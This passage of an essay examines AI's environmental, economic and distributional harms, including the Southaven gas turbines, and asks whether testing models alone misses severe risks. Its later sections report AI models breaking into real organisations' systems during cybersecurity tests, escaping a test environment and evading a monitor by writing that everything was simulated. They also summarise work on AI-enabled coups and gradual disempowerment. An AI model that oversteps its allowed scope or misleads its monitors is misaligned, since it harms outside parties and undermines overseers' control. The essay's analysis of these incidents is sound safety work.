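The writer Andy Masley, who has run an effective altruism group in Washington, made the best-known case against the alarm in *Using ChatGPT Is Not Bad for the Environment* (2025). Masley argues that a prompt is a negligible part of anyone's footprint, and that people who care about the climate should think about flights, heating and food instead of feeling guilty about a chatbot. A later essay, *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), makes a similar case about water, which data centres use much less of than farming does.

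The calculations above mostly support Masley on personal use. The IEA adds that if people replaced every conventional web search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use. But a personal footprint measures what one person could save by giving up AI, so it is the wrong measure for deciding whether a company should power a new site with gas.

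In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue against assuming that efficiency gains will reduce AI's total resource use. A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it. If the energy per task falls to a tenth, total energy use halves when people run five times as many tasks, but doubles when they run twenty times as many. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

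The IEA's figures look like a strong rebound effect. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean the data centres did about fifteen times as much work. The number of active users only tripled, so much of the growth probably came from heavier tasks.

The figures show that better chips alone can't be counted on to shrink the total, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became more useful and investors put large sums into the industry, so demand would have risen even at the old cost. Measuring the rebound would require estimating how much people would have used AI if it hadn't become cheaper.

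### Savings in other industries

AI could also reduce emissions outside the data centre, for example by cutting waste in factories or helping grid operators send more power through existing lines. The IEA calculates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than three times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030.

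This is a serious argument, but the potential saving of 13 exajoules depends on energy companies and factories overcoming the obstacles to using AI. The IEA's survey found that energy companies' biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving, though it says energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than this extra growth.

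The savings also don't require every data centre. A program that adjusts a cement kiln may need very little computing, and its benefits can't justify the electricity used by a video generator. A fair comparison would weigh the benefits of each use of AI against the energy it uses.

### Harms beyond the electricity meter

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that totals like these miss the more important part of the harm. They define systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from AI's integration into society and the economy rather than from its own use of resources. For instance, if AI software helped a company extract oil more cheaply, data centres' accounts would not include the extra emissions.

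They call these risks structural because they result from concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and secrecy. They argue that these conditions encourage rebound effects and path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. For example, a gas plant that a company builds for a data centre today may still be running in thirty years.

The evidence is less developed than the theory. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six people, two for each of three case studies: farming, oil and gas, and waste management. They say the interviews illustrate their framework and can't show how common the harms are. The work helps identify where to look for harms, but it doesn't justify adding a specific number of tonnes to the totals.

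The study counts against the broadest form of the claim that the safety field overlooked environmental harm. The German research ministry paid for it under a project called Systemic and Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence, so at least one funder grouped environmental harm with human extinction. Schön and colleagues also want developers to assess environmental and social harms before they release a model, which would make emissions part of the release decision that safety frameworks govern.

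In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) proposes "planet-centered" AI, which would be designed from the start to stay within the limits of ecosystems. Pérez-Ortiz credits AI safety and other approaches to responsible AI with showing that AI can do harm, but considers all of them too narrow. The ethics community shares much of the safety field's neglect of the environment. According to studies the paper cites, only 16 to 26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address the environment or non-human life.

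The paper's clearest example is the self-driving car. Automation cuts a car's operating emissions by about 21% on average, but easier travel could lead households to drive 2 to 47% further. Total emissions would fall by about a fifth at the low end of that range and rise by about 16% at the high end. The break-even point, around 27% more driving, falls within the range, so it is uncertain whether automation would raise or lower emissions. One study that included manufacturing and infrastructure found that self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones.

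Pérez-Ortiz concludes that AI is more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it when developers optimise it without considering wider consequences, and presents this as a claim that evidence could refute. The car figures show how such harm could happen, but not that it is the usual result. To establish that, researchers would need to compare many uses of AI, including the factory controls that the IEA expects to save energy.

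### Measured against a safety framework

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. We can express carbon emissions in dollars too, by multiplying them by an estimate of the damage each tonne does. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put that damage at about $190 per tonne. Other estimates are much lower or higher, partly because most of the damage comes decades later and economists disagree about how much to discount it.

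| Source of emissions | Carbon dioxide | Damage at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4, on the lower estimate | 3,088 tonnes | $0.6 million |
| ChatGPT prompts for a year, at 0.42 watt-hours each | About 160,000 tonnes | $31 million |
| All data centres in 2030 | About 300 million tonnes | $57 billion |
| All data centres, 2026–2035 | About 2.9 billion tonnes | $550 billion |

The last row assumes that emissions rise steadily between the IEA's figures for 2025, 2030 and 2035. AI causes only part of the damage in that row, but that part could still exceed $100 billion. The climate damage from a single model is thousands of times too small to count as severe under OpenAI's threshold, but the whole industry might reach it over ten years, even without counting the air pollution near power stations.

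Even at that level, the harm wouldn't be catastrophic in the sense that worries most safety researchers. Evans reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, which could be disastrous for many people, but data centres will cause only about 1% of carbon dioxide emissions in 2030. Closing them all would barely change the temperature. AI's direct contribution to climate change is a large but ordinary industrial harm, closer in size and kind to that of aviation, which accounts for about 2.5% of energy-related carbon dioxide.

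Lowering the threshold in a safety framework would do little about a harm like this, because each model's share stays small however large the total grows. No single car's exhaust does severe damage either, so governments limit what every car may emit per kilometre. A limit on emissions per unit of computing would work similarly, though the rebound figures suggest the total would also need a cap.

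## Who pays for AI infrastructure and who benefits

A cap on emissions would limit the damage done by the industry as a whole, but total emissions would be the same whether the exhaust blew over an empty desert or a primary school. Totals and averages don't show who gains and who loses, because a project can make a country richer overall and still leave one town worse off. The table shows an invented data centre with its own gas-fired power plant and converts every effect, including harm to health, into dollars a year.

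| Group | People | Gain or loss for the group | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners | 1,000 | +$60 million | +$60,000 |
| Users in other places | 1,000,000 | +$50 million | +$50 |
| The town beside the power plant | 20,000 | −$10 million | −$500 |
| Everyone | 1,021,000 | +$100 million | +$98 |

The average person gains $98, although everyone in the town loses. The project passes economists' Kaldor–Hicks test because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The winners could pay every resident $500 and still be $100 million ahead, but the test doesn't require them to pay anything. The net benefit can also rise as the town's losses grow. If the company saves $15 million by leaving out its pollution controls, and this costs the town another $12 million, the net benefit rises to $103 million.

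### The gas turbines outside Memphis

xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has two large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with more than 30 gas turbines, each the size of a tractor-trailer. They ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or permits under the Clean Air Act, according to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*.

The evidence on how those turbines affected the air is mixed. Researchers who analysed satellite data for TIME found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and helps to form smog, had risen by 79% right beside the site and by 9% in nearby Boxtown. The average across the area had risen by only 3%. Computer modelling based on the company's reported emissions predicted a very small effect. The city paid for air tests on two days in June 2025 and called the results "definitive and reassuring"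 in a news release that also described them as a snapshot (MLK50, 2025).

The evidence is much stronger for Colossus 2. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI ran trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data centre. By July 2026 there were 69 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

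Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used a satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour of daylight. They subtracted the level in similar places 10 to 20 kilometres from the turbines from the level within 5 kilometres, so that regional changes in weather or traffic would largely cancel out. They compared April to July 2026 with the same hours and dates in the two previous years. The local excess had grown by about half the earlier level of the gas. None of 656 urban locations across the United States had shown such an unusual rise in any year since 2020. The rise extended downwind and strengthened as xAI added turbines. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to account for it.

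About 116,000 people live in the area of greatest increase. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. About 76% of the area's residents are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in the county that contains Memphis. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor in recent use is about 25 kilometres away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about four premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Only 18% of those deaths are in Mississippi, while 35% are in Tennessee and the rest are further away, because nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles over hours as the wind carries them. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma, ozone and the particles the turbines emit directly.

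The actual death toll could be several times higher. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated that the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February. Qiang and colleagues had calculated 216 kilograms an hour from the type of each turbine and how much it ran. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies about 18 a year. Gauld and colleagues multiplied their satellite readings by 1.78 after checking the method against seven power stations that measure their own emissions, but even the uncorrected reading was more than twice the lower figure. Records of gas deliveries fit the lower figure better. Hourly emissions data from xAI would help to resolve the disagreement, but the company doesn't publish them.

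When xAI chose to generate its own power, it moved part of the health damage from its electricity use to particular neighbourhoods, and the nitrogen dioxide falls mainly on the ones closest to the turbines. A comparison of averages would miss much of this problem. Qiang and colleagues find that the turbines do about as much health damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, because some of the grid's power comes from coal. On that measure, xAI's decision appears to add no harm.

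Most of this harm is avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) is a system that converts nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 turbines have it, and fitting it to the others would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths. Whether it is worth the money depends on whose health counts and for how long:

- Over 30 years, the health benefits of SCR on a new turbine are about 1.5 times its cost if the calculation includes every state.
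- Over the same 30 years, they are less than 0.3 times its cost if it includes only Mississippi.
- Over one year, they are about 0.18 times its cost, even with every state included.

SCR for the turbine fleet would cost about $25 million a year, at the price Qiang and colleagues give for new turbines and on their lower emissions figure. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would be around $10 billion for a site the size of Colossus 2. Those who benefit could easily pay to prevent most of the loss, but for a long time nobody with authority over the site required them to.

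Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI said in its defence that it had relied on the regulator's advice. In June the US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. The department later filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

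*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but held that the court did not have to follow it. The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but does not yet order controls or penalties.

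Mississippi has set dates for the turbines to leave. A September order lets most of those without SCR stay until dates between March and July 2027, but permission for those with SCR expires at the end of 2026, so the cleaner turbines are due to leave first. The state has also approved a permanent plant on the same site with 41 turbines, all with SCR. Gauld and colleagues calculate that the temporary fleet emits about 19 times as much as the permanent plant's permit would allow.

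xAI has brought money to the area too. In 2025 Fortune reported that it was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a plant to recycle water, though E&E News says the company later delayed the water plant. A substation benefits the local utility's customers, but it does nothing for the air in Southaven.

### Electricity bills

Households can also pay for a data centre through their electricity bills, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. A utility that builds lines and substations for one huge customer may spread the cost across all its customers, and the extra demand can raise power prices across the region. But a big customer can also lower everyone else's bills if it covers a fair share of the utility's large fixed costs.

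The clearest evidence of a price rise comes from PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt a day for the year ending in May 2025 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the later auction's results without existing and expected data centres, and attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost to them. Some of that demand was only a forecast, so customers began paying for data centres that might never open.

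Wiser and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*. Between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. The researchers attributed much of the rise in other states to replacing old equipment, repairing storm damage and preventing wildfires. Both findings can be right, because new demand lowers bills when a grid has spare capacity and raises them when capacity runs short, and PJM's prices jumped after the study period. A state's average price also combines what households, shops and factories pay, so it can fall while households pay more.

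Utilities' contracts with data centres are often confidential, so outsiders can't easily check who is subsidising whom. One remedy is to put data centres in a customer class of their own. New Jersey did this in July 2026 with a package of laws that created a separate process for setting their rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from campaigners who wanted New York to do the same.

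### What data workers earn

The best-documented case of low pay in AI is still that of the Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in January 2023 that OpenAI agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, benefits and managers. Workers described reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. Some workers said the material had scarred them mentally.

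Companies now also buy data work from doctors, lawyers and programmers. In October 2025 Mercor, a firm that recruits such experts for AI developers, said it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. If one expert earns $85 an hour and nine labellers earn $2, the average wage is $10.30, even though nine of the ten people earn $2. The rise of expert work therefore doesn't show that conditions have improved for the people who read the worst material.

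It is also unclear how much of the low pay is due to AI. Wages in Nairobi were low before OpenAI arrived, and Sama's defenders can point out that many local jobs paid less. But the developer chooses whether the contract includes psychological care and a limit on daily exposure to disturbing content, and neither depends on local wages.

### Who owns the chips

Access to compute is more unequal than access to chatbots. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China 15%. Companies' share grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and most of the matching decline was in the share held by universities and governments. The dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total, so these figures are rough. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for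 AI in 2025. Scientists elsewhere can rent chips abroad, but their access then depends on foreign companies and foreign export rules.

Leading AI companies also depend on others in this way. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates cost $12.9 billion. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that Musk reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. If so, the owner of one AI company has some power to shut down part of a competitor's service. This affects Claude's safety, but testing Claude's weights could not reveal it.

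The people who live nearest to the chips don't get any special access to them. Someone in south Memphis lives near the turbines but can use Claude only on the same terms as someone in Oslo.

### How safety writers dealt with distribution

Some safety writers have made the question of who will benefit from AI their main subject. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits. The share rises with the company's profits as a fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose that output is $100 trillion and that a company owes nothing on its first $100 billion of profit, 1% of any profit between that and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above. A company that made $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, with $9 billion coming from the 1% band and $200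 billion from the 20% band.

The windfall clause is attractive because companies may agree to share a fortune while it is still unlikely, but would resist once they had it. Because it covers only future fortunes, the clause does nothing about present burdens. Its purpose is also to share gains with humanity in general, so even a company that paid in full would owe Southaven no particular compensation.

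*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is about people losing influence rather than money. It argues that governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area would then speed up its loss in others. For example, companies run mostly by AI could use their wealth to obtain favorable laws. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step could look sensible to the people taking it. In the end, humans might be unable to meet even their basic needs.

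This argument covers institutions in more depth than most safety research does, and parts of it could apply now. The Justice Department's decision to back xAI against the neighbours of a power plant is only weak evidence for it, because governments protected arms factories and steelworks from their neighbours long before AI. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* can also reply that voters might keep control of the state even if nobody needed their labour, since pensioners have considerable political power without working.

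*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route to power. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. A leader with enough AI systems could do without them. The danger grows if the systems obey one person, if someone has built secret loyalties into them, or if a small group has sole access to the strongest models. Who owns the compute matters because compute limits how many copies of a model anyone can run.

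| Work | What somebody gains or loses | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| *The Windfall Clause* | A share of enormous profits | Once a company earns them |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | People's influence over institutions | Mostly in the future, though it could begin now |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Control of a state | Once AI can replace officials and soldiers |
| The NAACP's lawsuit | Clean air in Southaven and Memphis | Since 2025 |

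The first three works show that the safety field did not ignore distribution altogether. Its writers concentrated on the possible effects of extremely powerful AI and left out most of the burdens that AI already creates. That choice fits the priority argument, since a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a polluting power plant. It fits the disembodied view less well, because all three works center on ownership, which is missing from that view.

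### New York's pause

In July 2026 New York became the first US state to halt permits for large data centres. On 14 July Governor Hochul signed an executive order that stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, as Foley explains in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, and it doesn't affect applications that were complete before 14 July or projects that need only local approval. The order is narrower than the one-year pause on building described in CBS News' *New York enacts country's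 first statewide moratorium on data centers*.

The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. It would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Hochul still had not signed the bill on 2 December, when supporters rallied to demand her signature, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. Business groups object that even the narrower pause could hurt the state's economy.

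Hochul's order states that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay to upgrade the grid for large users, and notes that data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand by May 2026. It also directs a state agency to advise towns on negotiating benefits such as childcare or direct payments. In the invented example, negotiating such benefits would be a way to make the winners compensate the losers. This works only for a town that has something to bargain with, and most of the people who breathe the exhaust from Southaven live in a different state from the officials who approved it.

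Opposition has spread well beyond New York. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups in 49 states fighting some 1,500 planned data centres, and described the opposition as separate disputes rather than one movement. According to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), the issue divides trade unions because construction workers want the building jobs while many office workers fear what AI will do to their own jobs. Industry groups blame part of the opposition on social media accounts linked to China.

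European protests began earlier. The Dutch government paused permits for the largest data centres for nine months in 2022, and Meta dropped plans for a data centre in Zeewolde that year after local opposition. In Spain, a group whose name means "Your Cloud Dries Up My River" has campaigned against a Meta data centre planned for Talavera de la Reina, in a dry part of the country.

In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. In February Anthropic promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres. These pledges address a real complaint, but they are voluntary, and they depend on someone calculating how much of a price rise a data centre caused, which researchers dispute. They also don't cover air pollution from data centres such as Colossus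 1, which Anthropic rented three months after making its pledge.

### Opponents of data centres and the safety field

That deal brought the two kinds of concern about AI into conflict. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than most of its rivals, but none of the capabilities it tracks would have led it to treat the choice of data centre as a safety question. In *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, the climate writer Ketan Joshi attacked the company for using a site notorious for polluting a Black community. Even Andy Masley, who had argued that concerns about AI's energy and water use are exaggerated, said he would not run his computing there.

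Masley has also made the fullest case against an alliance. In a 2026 essay, Masley, who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, argues that the opposition to data centres is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety. Several of the reasons concern what a moratorium would achieve:

- Companies refused by one county usually build in another. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere.
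- Companies train their leading models at perhaps a dozen sites, which local bans have mostly missed. The bans make AI slower and more expensive for the public without stopping the training runs that Masley fears.
- A politician who supports a moratorium looks tough on AI and may feel no need to regulate the models.
- Pressure to scatter the chips among smaller buildings would make dangerous training harder to monitor.

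Masley adds that people explaining why they oppose data centres rarely mention anything like catastrophic risk, and that believing AI is useless and wasteful makes it harder to take its dangers seriously. This is a good argument against treating a local moratorium as a safety policy, but a poor one against the moratorium itself. Most supporters want lower bills and cleaner air, and moving a data centre to another county does relieve the first county. Masley thinks residents who knew the full economic trade-offs would usually choose to let companies build. That may be true where a town collects the taxes, but it doesn't help people across a state line who get the pollution and can't vote on the project. Masley accepts that a national moratorium, combined with strict export controls, might be good policy.

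Other critics want the protesters to focus on ownership. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), Schneier and Sanders call local objections legitimate but worry that they distract from the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies. Their worry is close to the fear behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, and this overlap is the most obvious ground for an alliance with the safety field. However, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier dismisses much of the politics of safety as marketing and wants campaigns to talk about corporate power instead of superintelligence.

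Funding in this dispute is very uneven. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports AI-friendly candidates, started with $140 million, including $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* contrasts it with the Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller fund organised by ordinary employees of the leading AI companies.

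## What testing the model alone misses about severe risks

According to the distortion claim, leaving out the hardware, sites and owners behind a model also makes people misjudge severe risks such as engineered epidemics and AI that escapes control. A safety researcher could agree that the turbines in Southaven are a disgrace but say they have nothing to do with those risks. If the claim is right, the estimate of a severe risk should sometimes change while the model's weights stay the same.

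### Phishing emails and stolen weights

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link or attachment. The harm is in the linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, they argue that someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, and that the hardest steps take place in a laboratory.

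They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, like email scanners. Developers should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Testers should attack models to learn early what criminals will soon be able to do, not to certify the models as safe. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix would have to admit to releasing the model despite that danger.

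Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse, and they accept that some outputs, such as images of child sexual abuse, are harmful however they are used. Their argument is strongest where harmful and harmless requests look the same, and weaker where the model does most of the attack itself. When they wrote, a hacker still had to supply much of the skill. A model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity could break into well-defended systems without human help, and much less of that danger depends on context.

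*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Theft shows why the model matters. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without the developer's monitoring and account checks, and can often train away its refusals.

Capability tests are more conclusive when they find no danger than when they find one. If skilled testers with good tools can't get a model to do something dangerous, an ordinary criminal probably can't either, wherever the model runs. If the testers succeed, how much harm follows still depends on laboratories, locks, monitoring and the people who might notice.

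### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument resembles an older one in engineering. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that safety is "a system property, not a component property", a line that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes from her book. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief false signals, which was normal. The software, as specified, treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as designed, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

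Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Making each part more reliable would not have prevented it, because a part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. She also describes a chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals but is unsafe because it releases toxic material, perhaps continually. Her idea of safety therefore covers routine pollution as well as sudden accidents.

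Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) apply it to advanced AI.

1. They list the states the system must never enter, such as a model running with safeguards too weak for its abilities.
2. They turn each of these into a rule. In this case, the safeguards must match the model's actual abilities at all times, and if they fall behind, someone must strengthen them or restrict the model.
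3. They map who controls what, which actions each controller can take and what information comes back.
4. They look for unsafe control actions, such as switching monitoring on too late.
5. They work out how each of these could happen.

OpenAI broke the rule in step 2 when it left a model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's abilities. STPA would have led analysts to ask what happens when the estimate is wrong, which a better capability test alone would not do. But STPA produces scenarios rather than probabilities, so it can't rank one catastrophe above another. Analysts also have to decide where the system ends, for example whether to stop at the server or include the power station.

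Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for splitting a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training. They also object to a suggestion that a company's culture matters mainly for the safety of weaker models. In their view, a more capable model is more likely to need a safe organisation around it.

### What went wrong in the 2026 tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model tries to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. The instructions told each model that it had no internet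 access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that defence, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It named the open connection as the immediate cause, but also faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and for recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even though this could do harm.

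Anthropic then ran experiments that help separate the causes. Some changed the model and kept the situation the same, while others replayed part of an incident with different information.

| What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model, in a simulated version of the test | Severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, 33% with Mythos 5.1 and 31% with Opus 5 |
| Hints to Mythos 5 that the internet was real | It mentioned the possibility more often but acted much as before |
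| A plain statement to Mythos 5 that it had reached the real internet | It always gave up its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to continue |
| A reminder to Mythos 5 of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder had just arrived, but in 40% if it had arrived three turns earlier |
| A firm notice to Opus 4.7 that access was forbidden | The share of runs in which it touched the real company's system fell from about 69% to zero |

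The connection made outside damage possible, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without it. The model's behaviour largely determined whether an open connection led to an attack. Clear information in the instructions also stopped most of the harmful actions. The 82% figure probably overstates how often this would happen in practice, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also acted harmfully in these simulations only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

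For comparison, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection open in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. An open connection was therefore not enough to cause an attack, but AISI's set-up did contribute, since some of its prompts mistakenly made the task look impossible within the rules. People limited the damage. In the most serious case, a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software rejected harmful code from the model.

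If the two causes were independent, we could multiply their probabilities to get the risk of outside damage. If testers mistakenly connect one run in 1,000 to the internet, and the model then acts harmfully 82% of the time, they should expect 820 harmful runs in a million. A model with a 33% rate would reduce that to 330. Better isolation, with one mistake in 10,000 runs, would reduce it to 82 even with the worse model. An evaluator who looked only at the weights would give the same verdict at both levels of isolation, though the risk differs tenfold.

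The multiplication fails, however, if the model can open the connection itself. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment before it reached Hugging Face, so its own abilities helped to determine whether it was online. As models get better at breaking out, isolation will protect less and their behaviour will matter more, so the safety field has good reason to keep studying models.

Two details of the Anthropic cases closely resemble Leveson's accidents. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the stop command didn't work because of an error in the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into a stranger's machine. A test of whether it was willing to stop might have given a reassuring result. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the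 Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that everything was simulated. When researchers removed this written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that some tasks were impossible, but released a version trained without those exercises, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. Its pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this severe. None of them combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

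These incidents support the distortion claim for networks, instructions and relations between companies. They don't support extending it to mining or water, because knowing where the cobalt came from would not have changed anyone's estimate of what Mythos 5 might do.

### Collapse by accumulation

Slow harms could matter more if catastrophe can build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The decisive hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh considers the conventional one, is about abrupt, large-scale events caused by one very powerful system that can reach nearly everything, such as a superintelligence taking over. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many weaker systems each disrupt a few parts of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile.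 Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI has automated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

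A smaller invented example shows how separate assessments can miss this kind of risk. Suppose a region's power stations can supply 20% more than its peak demand. New data centres use up 8 percentage points of that reserve, the utility closes plants that supplied another 5 because of a faulty AI forecast, and cyberattacks keep 4 more out of service. Only 3 points remain, so the sudden loss of a single plant supplying 5 points now causes a blackout, though the original reserve would have covered it. Anyone assessing the data centres, the forecast and the cyberattacks separately would have concluded that none of them could cause a blackout alone.

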